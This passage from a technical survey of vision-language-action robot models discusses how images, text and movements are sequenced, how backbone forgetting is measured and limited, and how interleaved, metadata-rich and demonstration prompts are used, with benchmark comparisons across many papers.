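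On LIBERO, SUAVE scored 95.9%, slightly below π0.5's 97.4%. It outperformed π0.5 on DOMINO, a simulated benchmark with moving objects, although every model did badly there. When objects moved at constant speed, SUAVE succeeded in 18.7% of trials, π0-FAST in 10.8%, π0.5 in 6.2% and π0 in 3.6%. When they moved unpredictably, SUAVE's success rate fell to 8.2%. The constant-speed results cast some doubt on the HybridVLA group's view that continuous outputs suit moving objects better, since π0-FAST outputs tokens and succeeded about three times as often as π0.

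## Arranging the sequence and training on it

Once images, body state and movements are in a form that fits the sequence, developers decide how to order them, which tokens the model learns to predict, and which other tokens each position can attend to. Training on these sequences tends to damage the backbone's original language and vision skills, and several groups have tried to prevent this.

### Order, loss and attention

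A robot recording usually consists of images, joint readings and commands, with one line of instruction for the whole task. Developers who want the model to reason as well add text. A full sequence might run

instruction, memory, image 1, thought 1, movement 1, image 2, thought 2, movement 2, …

where the memory is a short summary of what the agent has already done, and each thought is a sentence or two about what to do next. The order matches the order in which things become available when the robot runs. If each thought came after its movement, the model would learn to explain movements it had already chosen. Qu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *EO-1*, mark the boundaries with eight special tokens, a beginning and an end each for text, images, body state and movements.

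The instruction comes from the user and the images come from the camera, so the model rarely needs to predict either. Developers leave such tokens out of the loss by multiplying each token's penalty by a mask M that is 1 or 0:

loss = −Σ M(j) × log p(token j | tokens before j).

Tokens with M = 0 are left out of the loss, but the model still takes them as input. In a round with a 64-token image, a 15-token thought and a 5-token movement, the loss would cover only 20 of the 84 tokens. Three quarters of those 20 are word tokens, so a developer may have to give the movement tokens extra weight.

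A second mask controls attention, the step in which each position mixes in vectors from other positions. Each position's score determines its share of the mixture, so scores of 2, 1 and 1 give shares of 58%, 21% and 21%. If the mask blocks the third position, the software adds minus infinity to its score, and the shares become 73%, 27% and 0%.

Language models usually let each token attend to earlier tokens but not later ones. But images and instructions arrive together, so some developers let their tokens attend to one another regardless of order. A model trained with both action tokens and an action head needs a further rule, because its training sequence contains every movement twice. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025), from Physical Intelligence, uses the following arrangement.

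| Position | What it may read |
|---|---|
| Images, instruction, body state written as text | one another |
| Action tokens (FAST) | images, instruction, body state and earlier action tokens |
| Action head's positions | images, instruction, body state and one another |

The head is not allowed to read the action tokens because it could copy the answer from them. HybridVLA puts its action tokens last for the same reason. Driess and colleagues also tried a version of HybridVLA, in which action tokens can read the continuous movement. It did much worse at putting objects into a drawer, and they attribute this to the attention mask.

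Flow matching causes another problem in long sequences. Training mixes noise into the movements, so the model would process the next image and thought after a noisy movement, whereas on the robot they follow a finished one. Qu and colleagues therefore split a sequence with two movements into three training examples. Only a movement at the very end of an example contains noise, and any earlier movements are clean.

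*Think Before You Act* (Mezghani, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of mixing words and actions in BabyAI, a simple grid world with written instructions. It inserted a caption describing the next subgoal wherever the subgoal changed. The trained model's next token determines whether it reasons or acts. If the token belongs to a caption, the software feeds it back to the model and continues. If it is an action, the game carries it out and returns a new observation.

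On the hardest level, the model with captions succeeded 85.2% of the time and the one without them 73.6%. On an easier level, captions made it slightly worse (96.4% against 97.9%). The baseline's result on the hardest level varied a lot over three training runs, with a standard error of 8 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Numbering tokens by their place in the sampled excerpt instead of the whole sequence lowered the score with captions to 78.1%.

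### OmniJARVIS

The most complete example of this layout is still the Minecraft agent that Wang, Cai and colleagues (2024) describe in *OmniJARVIS: Unified Vision-Language-Action Tokenization Enables Open-World Instruction Following Agents*. Its sequence has all the segments listed above. The loss covers only the thoughts and actions, and the instruction, memory and images serve as context.

OmniJARVIS writes each behaviour as five action tokens in a row. A behaviour is a stretch of up to 128 game steps, or about 6.4 seconds at Minecraft's 20 steps a second. An encoder turns the stretch into five numbers, which the software rounds to 8, 8, 8, 6 and 5 possible levels respectively, giving 8 × 8 × 8 × 6 × 5 = 15,360 possible codes. One token per code would have added 15,360 entries to the vocabulary, many of them rare in training. OmniJARVIS instead gives each level of each number its own token,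 which takes 8 + 8 + 8 + 6 + 5 = 35 entries.

A separate, smaller network, the decoder, takes the code and the current frames and selects the player's inputs. The group trained the encoder and decoder together to reproduce what human players did, so the code has to contain whatever the decoder cannot infer from the frames. This training needs no written labels. Training collapsed when the group tried a conventional learned codebook instead.

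The design falls between SayCan and RT-2. The language model picks from a fixed list, as in SayCan, and does not produce the movements itself. The list is far longer than SayCan's and comes from recordings of play. Its entries have no names, so a person cannot read the model's choice in plain words.

The recordings came from a public collection of Minecraft play that OpenAI had commissioned. They had no instructions, memories or thoughts, so the group had GPT-3.5 write them. It wrote the instructions and memories from a log of game events, such as which block the player had just broken. It wrote the thoughts by inferring the player's reasoning from the actions and from what was visible before and after them. This produced 600,000 recordings with about 900 million tokens. The group added 300,000 question-and-answer conversations about Minecraft, with about 90 million tokens. The paper gives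 the total as about one trillion tokens, presumably meaning one billion.

Wang and colleagues then trained versions with different segments and measured the loss on behaviour tokens in recordings held back from training.

| Text in the sequence | Loss on held-back recordings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Instruction | 0.51 |
| Instruction, image caption | 0.48 |
| Instruction, image caption, thought | 0.33 |
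| Instruction, image caption, thought, memory | 0.17 |

If these are average losses per token in the usual units, the model gave the correct token a typical probability of about 51% with no text and 84% with all of it. For a five-token behaviour, the corresponding probabilities are about 4% and 43%. The group considers instructions and thoughts the most important segments, but adding memory lowered the loss by just as much.

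The table probably overstates how much the text helps a running agent. GPT-3.5 was given the player's actions when it wrote the thoughts, including, it seems, those in the held-out recordings, so a thought could reveal the behaviour that followed. In a live game, the model has to generate its own thoughts without access to what comes next.

Images made less difference on this measure. The loss was 0.48 with images and captions, and 0.52 when the group used only written captions with a text-only language model.

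In actual play, OmniJARVIS succeeded 59% of the time on 30 tasks that begin with an empty inventory and end with a particular item, compared with 43% for the best text planner, DEPS, which writes goals in words for a separate controller. Its success rate ranged from 95% for wooden items to 8% for those that need diamonds. Among the harder groups of tasks, OmniJARVIS had its largest advantage over DEPS on food, at 44% to 12%. The OmniJARVIS paper attributes this to the text planners' controller, which was trained on few recordings with written labels for such tasks, whereas OmniJARVIS's own tokenizer needs no labels.

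The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, because OmniJARVIS had trained on Minecraft recordings and questions, while the text planners used general language models with examples in the prompt. In a closer test on four tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the codes with written subgoals and report that the codes were generally better.

The design helped less on short tasks. In tree chopping, OmniJARVIS averaged a reward of 10.8, compared with 14.3 for GROOT, a controller that takes a video as its instruction, and 11.0 for STEVE-I, which takes text. Each average comes from ten runs, and the rewards varied widely between runs.

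Another language model graded answers to questions about Minecraft. OmniJARVIS scored 8.40, GPT-3.5 scored 7.50 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 2.50. OmniJARVIS had trained on questions generated from the Minecraft wiki, so the result does not show that the model kept its general language ability. The group left that question to future work.

In the paper, the agent stops to think again every 128 steps according to a diagram's caption, but every 32 steps, or 1.6 seconds, according to the main text. The shorter interval would let the agent react sooner but needs four times as many runs of the large model.

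### Interleaved data since OmniJARVIS

Later groups kept the alternation of images, text and movements but mostly replaced behaviour codes with continuous movements. EO-1 has 3 billion parameters and uses the same transformer weights for words and movements, with only small input and output layers added for movements. Qu and colleagues built its interleaved data from robot recordings, in three formats. In the first, the model receives an image and answers a question about the next subtask. It then uses that answer as its instruction, predicts the movement, receives the new image and predicts whether the subtask is finished. In the second, it predicts the gripper's path as points in the image before it predicts the movement. In the third, it answers an unrelated question about the scene before it predicts the movement.

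Only 122,000 examples combine images, text and movements in this way, but they seem to have had a large effect. The group tested three versions on a real WidowX arm with changes to the scene, the wording and the object positions. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Overall | With reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Robot data and general image-text data | 0.34 | 0.35 |
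| Interleaved data | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Performance on position changes, in contrast, improved only from 0.67 to 0.73. Interleaving did not help with position changes at all on a sandwich-making task with less varied robot data. The extra text seems to help a robot more with understanding what someone wants than with making unfamiliar movements.

On the simulated LIBERO tasks, EO-1 succeeded 98.2% of the time without any interleaved data, so this benchmark can show little benefit from interleaving. A version that output its movements as FAST tokens scored 88.0%.

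Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BagelVLA*, add a predicted picture to each round. The model writes the next subtask, predicts how the scene will look once it is done, and then produces the movement:

p(subtask, future image, movement) = p(subtask) × p(future image | subtask) × p(movement | subtask, future image),

where every factor also depends on the instruction and the current images. Separate transformers handle text, images and movements, and exchange information through attention. The first two start from Bagel, a model that could already write text and generate pictures. The group trained them on planning and image prediction before it added the 2-billion-parameter action head.

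Full image generation is slow, so the group tested how much of it the action head needs. Finishing the image first took 6.1 seconds per chunk and gave a CALVIN score of 2.48 out of 5. Refining the image and actions together took 2.9 seconds and scored 2.04. Using only the internal vectors from the first refinement step took 1.4 seconds and scored 3.35, or 3.60 when the process began from the current image plus noise. In MMaDA-VLA's results, by contrast, joint refinement beat finishing the image first. Both sets of results suggest that a finished image is a poor basis for generating actions.

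The next table gives success rates in per cent on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and on two real-world tasks. In one, the robot stacks coloured cubes in a requested order, and in the other, it works out a sum and places the matching number blocks.

| Version | RoboTwin | RoboTwin, varied scenes | Cubes | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagelVLA | 75.3 | 20.9 | 73.3 | 63.3 |
| Without written subtasks | 54.0 | 19.2 | 43.3 | 33.3 |
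| Without predicted images | 56.7 | 18.0 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| π0 | 46.4 | 16.3 | 40.0 | 31.7 |

Both additions helped a lot in familiar scenes, but nearly all the advantage disappeared when the simulator varied the scenes. The comparison with π0 also reflects extra human labour, since people had marked the subtasks and key images in the real recordings.

Neither model has OmniJARVIS's written memory segment. A later design, *UniMPA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026), keeps the sequence short by storing past experience outside it, in searchable banks of image and movement records. Li and colleagues report 85.3% on LIBERO-Plus, against 73.6% for π0.5. But Syed and colleagues measured π0.5 at 84.7%, which would leave almost no gap. UniMPA also predicts future scenes, so its results cannot be attributed to memory alone.

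### Detecting damage to the backbone

An action loss does not reward a model for keeping its ability to read a sign or describe a photograph. Robot recordings have repetitive instructions and similar scenes, and enough training on them can overwrite those abilities. The robot may then fail with unfamiliar objects or pay too little attention to its instructions, though the latter also has other causes. The section on risks discusses whether trained refusals survive.

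The simplest check is to ask the starting VLM and the finished robot model the same questions about pictures. In the next table, the scores on TextVQA (questions about writing in photographs) come from *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025), and the scores on VQAv2 (questions about everyday photographs) come from *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026).

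| Robot model | Protection for the backbone | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | none | TextVQA | 42.5 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | none | VQAv2 | 53.8 | 9.9 |
| π0.5 | co-training | VQAv2 | 53.8 | 8.2 |
| VLM2VLA, movements as rare tokens | small weight changes | TextVQA | 68.9 | 64.2 |
| VLM2VLA, movements as text | small weight changes | TextVQA | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| π0.5, merged with its VLM | old weights mixed back in | VQAv2 | 53.8 | 48.7 |

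A low score can mean that a model has lost knowledge or only that it can no longer phrase an answer. OpenVLA scored zero on MMStar, a multiple-choice test where guessing earns about a quarter of the points, so it was evidently not giving usable answers. When asked to describe a kitchen scene, π0.5 produced relevant words such as "Kitchen pan" but no coherent sentence. Reading the outputs as well as scoring them can help distinguish these cases, as can giving the robot instructions that depend on the knowledge.

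*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) concerns continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another and may forget the earlier ones, so it does not necessarily contradict these results.

### Co-training

Co-training means mixing ordinary image and text data with the robot data, as the RT-2 group did. Driess and colleagues found that the image and text data mattered most when a mobile robot had to put objects it had never seen into a drawer. But π0.5 was also trained this way, and its VQAv2 score still collapsed. MolmoAct, another co-trained model, scored 57.5 on TextVQA but only 2.0 on AI2D, a test about diagrams. In the EO-1 experiments, adding general image-text data halved the robot's score.

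Hancock and colleagues point out that the right ratio of web to robot data is hard to find because each attempt requires training and testing a large model. The type of data may matter as much. Qu and colleagues think that text unrelated to robots made their model favour language patterns over physical detail. Their interleaved questions were about the robot's own scenes.

The two-phase training of π0.5 may also have contributed. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) explains that the backbone first learns from FAST tokens, then trains together with a new action head whose gradients can reach the backbone. It also notes that π0.5 retains more of its ability to follow instructions than π0 does. A model can evidently follow commands reasonably well after losing most of its ability to answer questions in words.

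### Blocking gradients from the action head

A new action head can damage the backbone because the head's weights start out random and affect which way training first changes the backbone. Suppose the backbone outputs a number b = 2, the head multiplies it by a weight h, and the result should be 10. If h starts at 3, the result is 6, and training pushes b up. If h starts at −3, the result is −6, and training pushes b down.

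Driess and colleagues block this signal, a method they call knowledge insulation. The head reads the backbone's vectors as usual, but training treats those vectors as fixed numbers when it computes the head's gradients. As *FineART* (2026) shows in a derivation, the block changes which weights receive gradients and leaves the model's computation as it was. The backbone still has to learn about movement, so it trains at the same time to predict FAST tokens:

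loss = token loss (trains the backbone) + flow-matching loss (trains only the head).

On the robot, the head produces the movements and the model does not generate the FAST tokens.

The group compared this with several alternatives on real robots. The insulated model did best at putting objects into a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen. Without the block, the robot had trouble following instructions. In a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance, and π0-FAST took twice as long to clear the table because it generates movements slowly. Training with both kinds of output takes about 20% more computation per step, but the faster learning more than makes up for it.

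Results were closer on DROID, a set of tabletop tasks with a real arm, where the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On LIBERO's long tasks, the insulated model reached 85.8%, below the 94.5% of OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts all its movements in parallel. The block also mattered less when training included general image and text data, because the model without the block could then follow instructions well too. Driess and colleagues say that instruction following is still far from perfect.

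These experiments measure robot behavior, so their results are not directly comparable with the before-and-after scores in the table. They are still good evidence that gradients from a new head cause harm. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists both the problem and this remedy as common to several kinds of action head. Physical Intelligence adopted the method for its π0.6 model.

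Freezing the whole backbone would protect it completely, but Driess and colleagues report 0% performance when they tried it, because their VLM had learned nothing about robots beforehand. Freezing can work in other models. GR00T N1.5, which keeps its language backbone frozen, scored 75% in the EO-1 group's instruction-following tests, compared with 66% for π0.

### Writing movements as ordinary language

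Hancock and colleagues address forgetting through the training data. Before any robot training, their VLM, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, assigned a much higher probability to movements written as text than to movements written with rarely used tokens. They argue that a model should forget less if it has to change less to produce the new outputs.

Gemini first rewrote robot recordings as text at three levels: a subtask, a rough direction ("move down and slightly forward") and a list of numbers for the movement. Gemma was then trained on this text with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, LoRA might train one table of 4,000 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,000. Multiplying the two gives a correction the size of the original table, but training adjusts only 128,000 numbers instead of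 16 million.

The resulting model, VLM2VLA, kept at least 85% of Gemma's score on each of 12 picture-question tests. Most of this protection came from LoRA rather than from plain text, since a second version that replaced the digits with ten rare tokens did about as well on these tests.

The wording mattered more on the robot. When asked to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character, the version with plain text succeeded in 60% of 30 trials and the one with rare tokens in 30%. Both had kept the knowledge, but the rare-token version was apparently less able to use it when choosing a movement. VLM2VLA also did much better than OpenVLA with instructions in Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. OpenVLA was best at the two simplest familiar tasks, probably because it had trained on far more robot data.

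VLM2VLA is too slow for most robots. One cycle of movement generation took a median of 6.1 seconds, and a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to check whether each subtask was complete. VLM2VLA also cannot rotate the robot's gripper, and it was trained for only one type of arm.

### Mixing the old weights back in

Aissi and colleagues try to repair a model after robot training. They subtract the original VLM's weights from the robot model's to find the change that training made. Undoing part of this change across all the weights fails. When half of it was left in π0-FAST, the model's VQAv2 score rose only to 21.7 and the robot completed no tasks.

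Their method splits the change in each layer into many independent components and learns how much of each to keep:

new weights = VLM weights + Σ α(k) × component k, with each α between 0 and 1.

Training changes only the α values, using LIBERO robot data and the VLM's own descriptions of the same scenes. For π0.5, this raised the VQAv2 score from 8.2 to 48.7, while average success on three LIBERO task sets fell only from 91% to 90%. This suggests that the changes needed for acting are largely separable from those that ruined language in this model. However, the group tuned and tested the robot side on the same family of tasks, and LIBERO hardly requires the recovered knowledge, so it is unclear whether a robot using the repaired model would handle unfamiliar requests better.

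The repair worked less well for π0-FAST. Its VQAv2 score reached only 28.9, and its LIBERO success rate fell from 80% to 71%. Aissi and colleagues think this is because π0-FAST produces words and movements through the same output layer, which makes the two harder to separate. If they are right, this kind of damage is harder to undo in a model with a fully shared token stream than in one with a separate action head.

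## Giving instructions as pictures, demonstrations and detailed commands

A model that reads everything as one sequence has no special slot for the instruction. It computes

p(movement | prompt, current images, body state),

and the prompt can contain anything that the software can turn into vectors of the right length. A photograph of a cup can stand where the words "the blue cup" would otherwise go, as pictures could in PaLM-E's prompts. The same openness lets text or pictures in the scene act as instructions, a danger that the section on risks covers.

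A model that accepts a photograph as input may not be able to use it as an instruction. If every picture in its training data came from the robot's own cameras, it has only learned to treat pictures as views of the present scene. Given a photograph of a folded shirt showing the goal, it might act as if the shirt were already folded. Developers therefore train the model on the kinds of prompt they want to use, or start from a backbone already trained on similar mixtures of pictures and text and hope that it generalises.

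### VIMA

Jiang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) ran an early large test of this idea in *VIMA*. They wrote robot tasks as text and images in any order, a format now called an interleaved prompt. The prompt for a rearrangement task was a request to match a scene, followed by a picture of it. The prompt for an imitation task was a request to move a wooden cube along the path shown in four video frames. Other prompts taught a made-up word such as "dax" with a picture, then used it in a command. Until then, goal pictures, demonstrations and written commands had usually needed different models.

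The VIMA group built 17 tasks in a simulator and kept four of them out of training. For each of the other 13, a script with access to the true position of every object generated 50,000 demonstrations. The tests had four levels of difficulty: new object positions, new combinations of familiar objects and textures, new objects, and new tasks with unfamiliar prompt templates. On the hardest level, VIMA's success rate was up to 2.9 times that of alternative designs trained on the same data.

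VIMA, however, uses two networks rather than a single token stream. One encodes the prompt, and the other chooses the movements and attends to the encoded prompt in every other layer. A GPT-style version that put the prompt and the robot's history in one sequence did worse. This is weak evidence against the single sequence, because the GPT-style version also compressed each image into one vector, while VIMA used an object detector to produce a separate token for every object. The networks that chose the movements were also small, with 2 to 200 million parameters, and the researchers found that VIMA's design choices mattered most in the smallest ones.

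VIMA's output was still quite restricted. It chose where to pick something up, put it down or wipe, and the simulator's built-in skills carried out the movements.

### Interleave-VLA

Three years later, in *Interleave-VLA*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) brought interleaved prompts to models that control a robot's movements directly, with only small changes to the models. In OpenVLA, they replaced the VLM with one that already accepted text and images in any order. In π0, they kept the network and changed only how the software assembles the input. π0's VLM had not been trained on interleaved prompts before, but it learned to use them.

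Most of the work went into the data, because robot recordings come with instructions in words only. Fan and colleagues converted these instructions automatically. For "place the blue spoon into the silver pot", a language model picked out the two objects. A detector then found each one in the recording's video frames and cropped it, and the crops replaced the words for the objects. For objects that the detector often missed, such as eggplants, a VLM checked the crop and, if necessary, marked points on the object for a program that traces outlines. This raised the share of correct crops for difficult objects from under 50% to 95%. The group processed 11 public datasets this way and obtained 210,000 recordings covering 3,500 different objects.

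The next table compares the interleaved and ordinary versions of π0 in simulation, after both trained on the same robot recordings. I calculated the average in the first row from the four familiar tasks.

| Test | π0, text prompts | π0, interleaved prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 69.2% | 71.0% |
| New backgrounds and lighting | 71.4% | 73.4% |
| New objects of a familiar category | 26.7% | 63.7% |
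| Objects of a new category | 21.0% | 53.0% |

Fan and colleagues summarise this as two to three times better generalisation. That holds for new objects, but the difference is negligible in new surroundings. This makes sense because a text prompt requires the model to link an unfamiliar word to an object's appearance, while with a picture it only has to find a matching region in the camera image. In these tests, the software had cropped the picture from the robot's own view.

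A picture in an instruction can identify an object without showing the robot how to grip it. In tests on a real arm, the robot was asked for a spatula, which was not in its demonstrations for the task. The text version picked the right object in 8% of trials and the interleaved version in 100%, but the interleaved version completed the task in only 25% of trials, compared with 8% for the text version.

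The model also followed prompts with hand-drawn sketches and photographs from the internet. Across 12 such prompts, it picked the right object at least 86% of the time and finished the task in 49% to 81% of trials. Fan and colleagues say that neither kind of picture was in the training data. The sketches are better evidence of generalisation, because the main model had probably seen internet photographs in training. In a separate test, the group got its best results by training on a mixture of cropped pictures and internet photographs, and that version's score on familiar tasks is identical to the main model's.

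Interleaved prompts make the sequence longer, and the group found that training takes more computation and often more steps.

### The π0.7 prompt

A cropped picture tells the robot which object to use. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, announced in April 2026, also takes instructions about how to do the job. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, give an example for peeling vegetables:

| Part of the prompt | Example | Meaning |
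|---|---|---|
| Task | peel vegetables | the whole job |
| Subtask | pick up the peeler | the next step |
| Subgoal images | up to three pictures | how the scene should look shortly, from each camera |
| Speed | 8000 | length of the whole job in time steps, to the nearest 500 |
| Quality | 5 | a score from 1 to 5 |
| Mistake | false | whether this stretch contains an error |
| Control mode | joint | commands for the joints or for the gripper's position |

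At 50 steps a second, a speed of 8,000 means 160 seconds.

The speed, quality and mistake labels, which the group calls episode metadata, exist mainly because of the training data. Developers usually discard clumsy or failed recordings, since a model that learns by imitation would copy them. If a third of the recordings of a task contain a fumbled grasp, an accurate imitator should fumble about a third of the time. With a label in the prompt, the same recordings teach two separate things,

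p(movement | mistake: false) and p(movement | mistake: true),

and the user can ask for the first. Ai and colleagues could therefore include failures, slow demonstrations and recordings of earlier models at work. Human annotators supplied the quality scores and marked the mistakes. When the robot runs, the software always requests quality 5 and no mistakes. It sets the speed to the 15th percentile of recorded durations for the task, which means faster than about 85% of the recordings.

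During training, the group randomly leaves out parts of the prompt so that the model can later work with whichever parts a user provides. It removes all three metadata labels in 15% of examples. In the remaining examples, each label has a 5% chance of removal, so a given label is present about 81% of the time (0.85 × 0.95). The control mode is always present.

Subgoal images, which show the scene a few seconds later, appear in only 25% of examples. When the model has these images, it only has to work out which movement connects the present scene to the later one. This is much easier, and the model learns it faster, but a model that always had subgoal images might learn little about choosing a movement from words. In 30% of the examples with subgoal images, the group also removes the written subtask, so the model has to get the next step from the images.

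Leaving out labels has another use. The software can run π0.7 both with and without the metadata and exaggerate the difference:

guided step = step with labels + β × (step with labels − step without labels).

The steps here are flow matching's refinement steps. If a step would change one command by 0.50 with the labels and by 0.45 without them, β = 1.7 makes the change 0.50 + 1.7 × 0.05 = 0.585. The group used β values from 1.3 to 2.2 to improve performance on dexterous tasks.

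### Where the subgoal images come from

A user could supply a subgoal image but would rarely have a picture of the scene as it should look four seconds later, so a second network generates the images. The group calls this network a world model. It has 14 billion parameters and started from Bagel, the image generator that BagelVLA also uses. It takes the current camera images, the written subtask and the metadata, and predicts how the scene will look from each camera at the end of the subtask. A predicted picture from the wrist camera can show where to hold the handle, which the instruction "Open the fridge door" leaves out.

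The software requests new pictures whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds. Generating them takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 graphics cards, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. π0.7 itself takes 38 to 127 milliseconds per chunk on one card.

Generated pictures contain errors that real ones do not. If π0.7 had trained only on real future frames, it might have relied too heavily on generated ones or failed to interpret them, so the group trained it on both kinds. A quarter of the real frames came from the end of the current subtask, and the rest came from random moments in the next four seconds.

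Either a person or a third network with the same architecture as π0.7 can choose the subtasks. π0.7 is thus less unified than its prompt suggests. Its backbone, with 4 billion parameters, reads text, images and body state as one sequence, but an action head with 860 million parameters produces the movements. As in other models with knowledge insulation, action tokens exist only during training. Separate models generate the pictures and the written steps, which π0.7 receives in its prompt.

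### How well the longer prompt works

Ai and colleagues tested the metadata most directly with laundry. They ranked their human demonstrations by speed and quality, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them, each time with and without metadata. As they added worse recordings, performance kept improving with metadata but could decline without it. Removing the metadata from the full model also reduced its performance on espresso making, box building and laundry, with the largest loss in successes per hour.

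On those tasks, π0.7 matched specialist versions of its predecessor that had each been trained on one task by trial and error, and it was faster than they were at box building and the most varied laundry task. But its training data included recordings of those specialists. A version trained without any recordings of earlier models did worse, so the result depended on both the labels and the specialists' data.

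The group tested how well π0.7 follows instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions in a row, such as to tidy objects, use furniture or clean up a spill. π0.7 followed considerably more of them than π0.5 or π0.6. The three models differ in their data and architecture as well as their prompts, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the longer prompt.

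The "reverse" tasks reveal more about whether a robot follows instructions. A robot that has always put trash in the bin and dishes in a tub may do so whatever the instruction says, because the scene alone was enough to predict the movement in training. Ai and colleagues told the robot to put dishes in the bin and trash in the tub. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when it had been trained only on the reverse. Earlier models struggled with both tasks, and π0.7 did much better.

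On the microwave task, however, π0.7 needed the generated subgoal images to succeed. The world model, which had learned from web images and videos, could generate a picture of food in the fridge, and π0.7 could then act to match it. Much of the ability to follow this unusual instruction came from the world model. Generated pictures also helped with indirect requests, such as one for the fruit on the largest plate.

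A person can coach the robot through an unfamiliar job one step at a time. π0.7 would fail if simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, because the job has several stages and can take five minutes. With instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer", it could load an air fryer, empty one and toast a bagel. Earlier models did very poorly with the same coaching. The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train the network that chooses subtasks, and the robot could do five tasks alone about as well as it had with a coach. Nobody had to steer the arms to record these tasks. The method teaches a new order of steps, but π0.7 must still be able to carry out each step.

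The group used shirt folding to test whether the prompt could help transfer a skill to a different robot. It had recorded most of its folding on a small two-armed robot and none on the UR5e, a longer and much heavier industrial arm. With subgoal images, π0.7 folded shirts on a pair of UR5e arms with 80% success and average task progress of 85.6%. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with these arms, made three attempts each and reached 80.6% success and 90.9% progress. π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, whereas people working with the smaller robot had often tilted the gripper. The operators had no practice before their first attempt and would presumably improve, so the comparison does not show that π0.7 matches people who know the robot.

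Success rates were generally 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, compared with more than 90% on many familiar ones. Ai and colleagues say they cannot be certain which tasks are new to the model, because related behaviour may be in the data under another label. Removing the most varied 20% of the robot data reduced performance on short unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random 20%. Even with a flexible prompt format, the model still needs training data that cover something similar to the request.

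### Demonstrations without further training

A demonstration in the prompt can supply some of what the training data lack. Gato already used recorded demonstrations as prompts, but only for tasks in its training set. Language models can often infer a new pattern from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. The weights stay fixed, and the examples influence the output only through attention. Two 2026 systems apply in-context learning to robots with GPT-6 Astra, which outputs the target positions or movements itself.

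In RoboICL, by Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboICL*, the prompt contains excerpts from one or more recorded demonstrations, excerpts from the robot's current attempt, and the present camera images. Both kinds of excerpt have the same form:

images before, movements, report on what happened, images after.

The report includes how many of the commands the robot carried out and how far it ended up from the target. Because the formats match, the model can compare its last movement with the corresponding one in the demonstration. A marker shows where the software left out part of a recording, so two distant moments do not look consecutive.

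The model's interface allows 50 images per request, and each excerpt needs two, so including a demonstration leaves less room for the robot's memory of its own attempt. Liu and colleagues compared four ways of dividing 24 excerpts between demonstration and memory on four simulated tasks, with five trials per task. The scores are average progress out of 100.

| Excerpts from the demonstration | Excerpts from the current attempt | Score |
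|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 57.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 80.3 |
| 16 | 8 | 80.0 |
| 22 | 2 | 60.8 |

A more detailed demonstration did not make up for forgetting what the robot had already tried.

On a real arm, the group tested three tasks with five trials each: putting a peg in a hole with a tolerance of one millimetre, folding a towel along its diagonal, and building a small bridge. Average progress rose from 14 without a demonstration to 63 with one and 79 with three. Without a demonstration, 11 of the 15 trials earned no points. GPT-6 Astra presumably knew what a folded towel looks like, so the examples probably helped mostly by showing which numbers move this arm usefully. Even with three demonstrations, the robot stalled at the hardest part of the peg task in three of five trials. It reached the hole, but the camera images hardly changed after contact.

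The towel task also shows how a demonstration can mislead. With three demonstrations, the robot scored 100 on the original towel and 90 on an unfamiliar one, but only 40 on a larger towel. Liu and colleagues think it followed the demonstrated motion too closely. A person who watches someone fold a towel understands that the corner should meet the opposite corner. But the recording also includes how far the corner moved, and nothing in it indicates that this distance is incidental.

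In simulation, one demonstration raised the score for building a tower from 16 to 100 but lowered the score for sorting objects from 100 to 71. The demonstration may have displaced useful memory, since the version with it had room for only 12 excerpts from its own attempt, compared with 25 for the version without it. The drop may also be exaggerated because each score comes from only five trials. In a test with 50 trials, the version with a demonstration scored 85.5 at sorting.

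The method is slow and uses a lot of computation. Building a tower took 59 minutes and 5.0 million tokens without a demonstration. With one, the robot needed fewer attempts, so the task took 38 minutes and 3.3 million tokens. For sorting, however, the demonstration raised the total from 2.6 to 5.6 million tokens. The provider had already processed and stored more than 90% of the input, which reduces the cost per token.

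*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-Policy, which accepts more kinds of prompt: goal pictures, videos of people, videos of robots, recorded robot movements and gestures from a person nearby. GPT-6 Astra chooses target positions for the grippers, and conventional software works out the path. Each condition had three trials.

| Task | No example | Video only | Video and recorded movements |
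|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a red towel | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (human) | not tested |
| Pick up a notebook | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (human) | not tested |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (robot) | 3 of 3 |
| Remove and reinsert a plug | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 (robot) | 2 of 3 |

A human video contains no robot commands, so the model has to translate what the hands do into positions for its own grippers. The recorded movements fill in what happens between the video frames. The bottle prompt had 13 frames but 205 recorded positions and gripper states.

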